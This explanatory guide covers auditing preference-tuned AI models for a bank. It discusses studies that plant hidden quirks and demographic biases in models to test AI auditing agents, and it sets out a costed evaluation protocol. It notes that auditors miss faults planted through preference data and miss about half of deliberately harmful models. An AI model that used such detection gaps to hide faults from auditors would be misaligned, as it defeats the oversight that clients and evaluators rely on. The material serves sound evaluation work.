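A good score on planted faults is useful only if those faults resemble the ones tuning produces by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each version showed its quirk about equally often.

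One of their tools was a model trained to describe another model's internal activity. An AI investigator using it found the right quirk 41% of the time on average, but only about 11% of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into the preference data for the model's original DPO training. A vendor's raters would introduce a fault by accident in roughly the same way, so an evaluator that does well on crudely planted faults may do much worse on faults from preference tuning. The tools generally worked better when they could compare the model with its starting version, which is another reason for the bank to keep a copy of that version.

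Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in medical models and audited 163 of the models. The auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Models that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the racial bias, but models that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less about the sex bias. Such damage has no simple correction, so whoever plants the faults should check that the faulty copies still handle ordinary requests as well as the clean ones.

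Somebody also has to decide whether a finding matches the planted fault. In *Pando* (2026), which uses a strict method, researchers train a model to follow an exact decision rule, and the auditor has to predict its decisions on new cases. To pass such a test, an auditor would need to notice that the bank's assistant approves refunds only for long-standing customers, because knowing only that it seems "inconsistent about refunds" would not be enough to predict its decisions.

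### What seven out of ten means

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI red teamer had uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Suppose a vendor reports the same result. The usual margin-of-error formula is unreliable for so few cases, but an exact 95% interval is easy to calculate. Its lower end is the detection rate $p$ at which seven or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

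$$\sum_{k=7}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.35$$

If a vendor finds seven of ten planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. The vendor might miss two faults in three or fewer than one in ten. If it found 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 79%. Either result applies only to faults like the planted ones.

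The vendor also has to report its false alarms, because an evaluator that flagged every model would catch every faulty one. Suppose the vendor flags seven of ten faulty copies and two of ten clean ones, and one tuned model in ten has this kind of fault. Out of 100 tuned models, it would flag 7 of the 10 faulty ones and 18 of the 90 clean ones, so 18 of its 25 warnings would be false. With only ten clean copies tested, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

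A vendor can afford a planted-defect test, but a small client probably can't. Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 to tune each model, so ten faulty and ten clean copies would cost about $2,400. Having people evaluate all twenty would cost more. It makes more sense for an outsider to plant the faults and for the vendor to take the test once a year and show the result to all its clients. A vendor that knows it is being examined will probably use its best testers, so the result will be closer to its best work than to its everyday work.

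The bank can run a much cheaper version itself by slipping 20 answers it knows are bad and 20 it knows are good among those the raters are grading. This reveals careless grading within a day, but it doesn't show whether the vendor's red teamers are good at provoking bad answers.

### A protocol for the bank

The bank wants to know whether preference tuning has improved its customer assistant without weakening the assistant's safeguards. The plan below uses 300 real customer requests and 100 attempts at fraud or abuse that the bank's staff write. The costs are illustrative and are based on labour at $50 an hour and three minutes to grade each answer.

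| Step | Failure it catches | Rough cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the measures, the rule for ties and the pass mark before tuning | Criteria that move to suit the result | $800, for two people for a day | A measure that never matched the bank's needs |
| Set aside 400 requests that the vendor never sees | Tuning towards the test | $2,000, at six minutes per request | Rare faults and new kinds of request |
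| Hire raters who had no part in the tuning | Raters rewarding habits they taught the model | $1,000 for the tuned model's answers | Mistakes that any rater would make without the bank's rules |
| Put the same requests to the starting model | Gains that come from easier questions, and faults that tuning introduced | $1,000 for the extra answers | Side effects on subjects outside the test |
| Run the 100 hostile requests twice more on each model | A lucky or unlucky run | $1,000 | A failure in one of 20,000 conversations |
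| Have someone else regrade 200 answers without the models' names | Careless or biased grading | $500 | A poor choice of requests |
| Obtain every answer, log and preference pair | Dropped runs, and tests of the wrong version | $400 to check them | Tests that the vendor never logged |
| Get the evaluator's ties in writing | Commissions, owners or renewal deals the bank didn't know about | $100 | Bias from the ties it discloses |

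The total is $6,800, about 14% of the $50,000 that the small bank in the earlier example had for testing. It doesn't include red teaming by specialists, who might think of attacks that the bank's staff wouldn't.

The criteria should be specific enough that two people would reach the same verdict. For example, the bank could require that the gain on real requests be larger than its margin of error and that the tuned model answer no more of the hostile requests than the starting model. If the tuned model handles 45 of the 300 real requests better and 21 worse, the gain is 8 percentage points, give or take about 5, which meets the first requirement. The bank should date this document and give a copy to someone outside the project.

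If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the bank will need new requests for each round. It should also hire the raters from a different supplier if possible. Collecting repeated answers from the finished model, as in the table, is enough unless the vendor claims that its method works reliably. Testing that claim would take several training runs with different seeds.

The blind regrade works best if the bank chooses the sample after the vendor has submitted its grades. Suppose the vendor reports 40 failures among the 800 answers from the first run. A second grader checks all 40, plus a random 160 of the 760 answers that passed, and decides that 8 of those 160 should have failed. That is 5%, so the vendor has probably missed about 38 failures, nearly as many as it reported. The true number could be from about 15 to 75, but either way the bank can't rely on the vendor's count.

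The vendor may have tested a safer version of the model than the one it delivered, and a regrade wouldn't detect this. To check, the bank's staff should send the delivered assistant a few dozen of the requests. The wording of its responses will vary, but a model that refused nearly every hostile request in the report shouldn't answer a third of them on the bank's own system.

Disclosure is the weakest step, because knowing about a conflict of interest doesn't tell the bank how much to adjust the score. It is still worth $100 because the bank can respond to what it learns. For instance, if the evaluator belongs to the company that makes the starting model, the bank can send more answers for regrading.

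### What a small client can afford

Fixing the criteria, obtaining the raw material and getting the ties in writing cost $1,300 in total and suit almost any client. The client should put the last two in the contract, because the vendor has little reason to agree to them once it has won the work.

For another $1,000 or so, the client can set aside 100 requests, put them to both models and have its own staff grade the 200 answers. A colleague can first remove the models' names and shuffle the answers. With so few requests, an 8-point gain would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so this test would reveal a large failure but not a modest improvement. The client can save money on repeated runs by including only the hostile requests that either model answered.

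An AI auditor is a cheap extra check. Egler and colleagues spent about $1 on each audit in which the auditor used the training data and questioned both models, so ten audits and a review of them should cost little more than $10, plus setup work. A warning gives the client a specific problem to investigate, but no warning is only weak evidence of safety, because the combined audits missed about half of the deliberately harmful models and the researchers say subtle, accidental damage is still hard to detect.

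Small clients can reasonably skip the planted-defect test and ask whether the vendor has taken one. They can collect fresh customer requests at any time, but they should test the starting model and save its answers before tuning begins, because it may no longer be available once the tuned model is in use.
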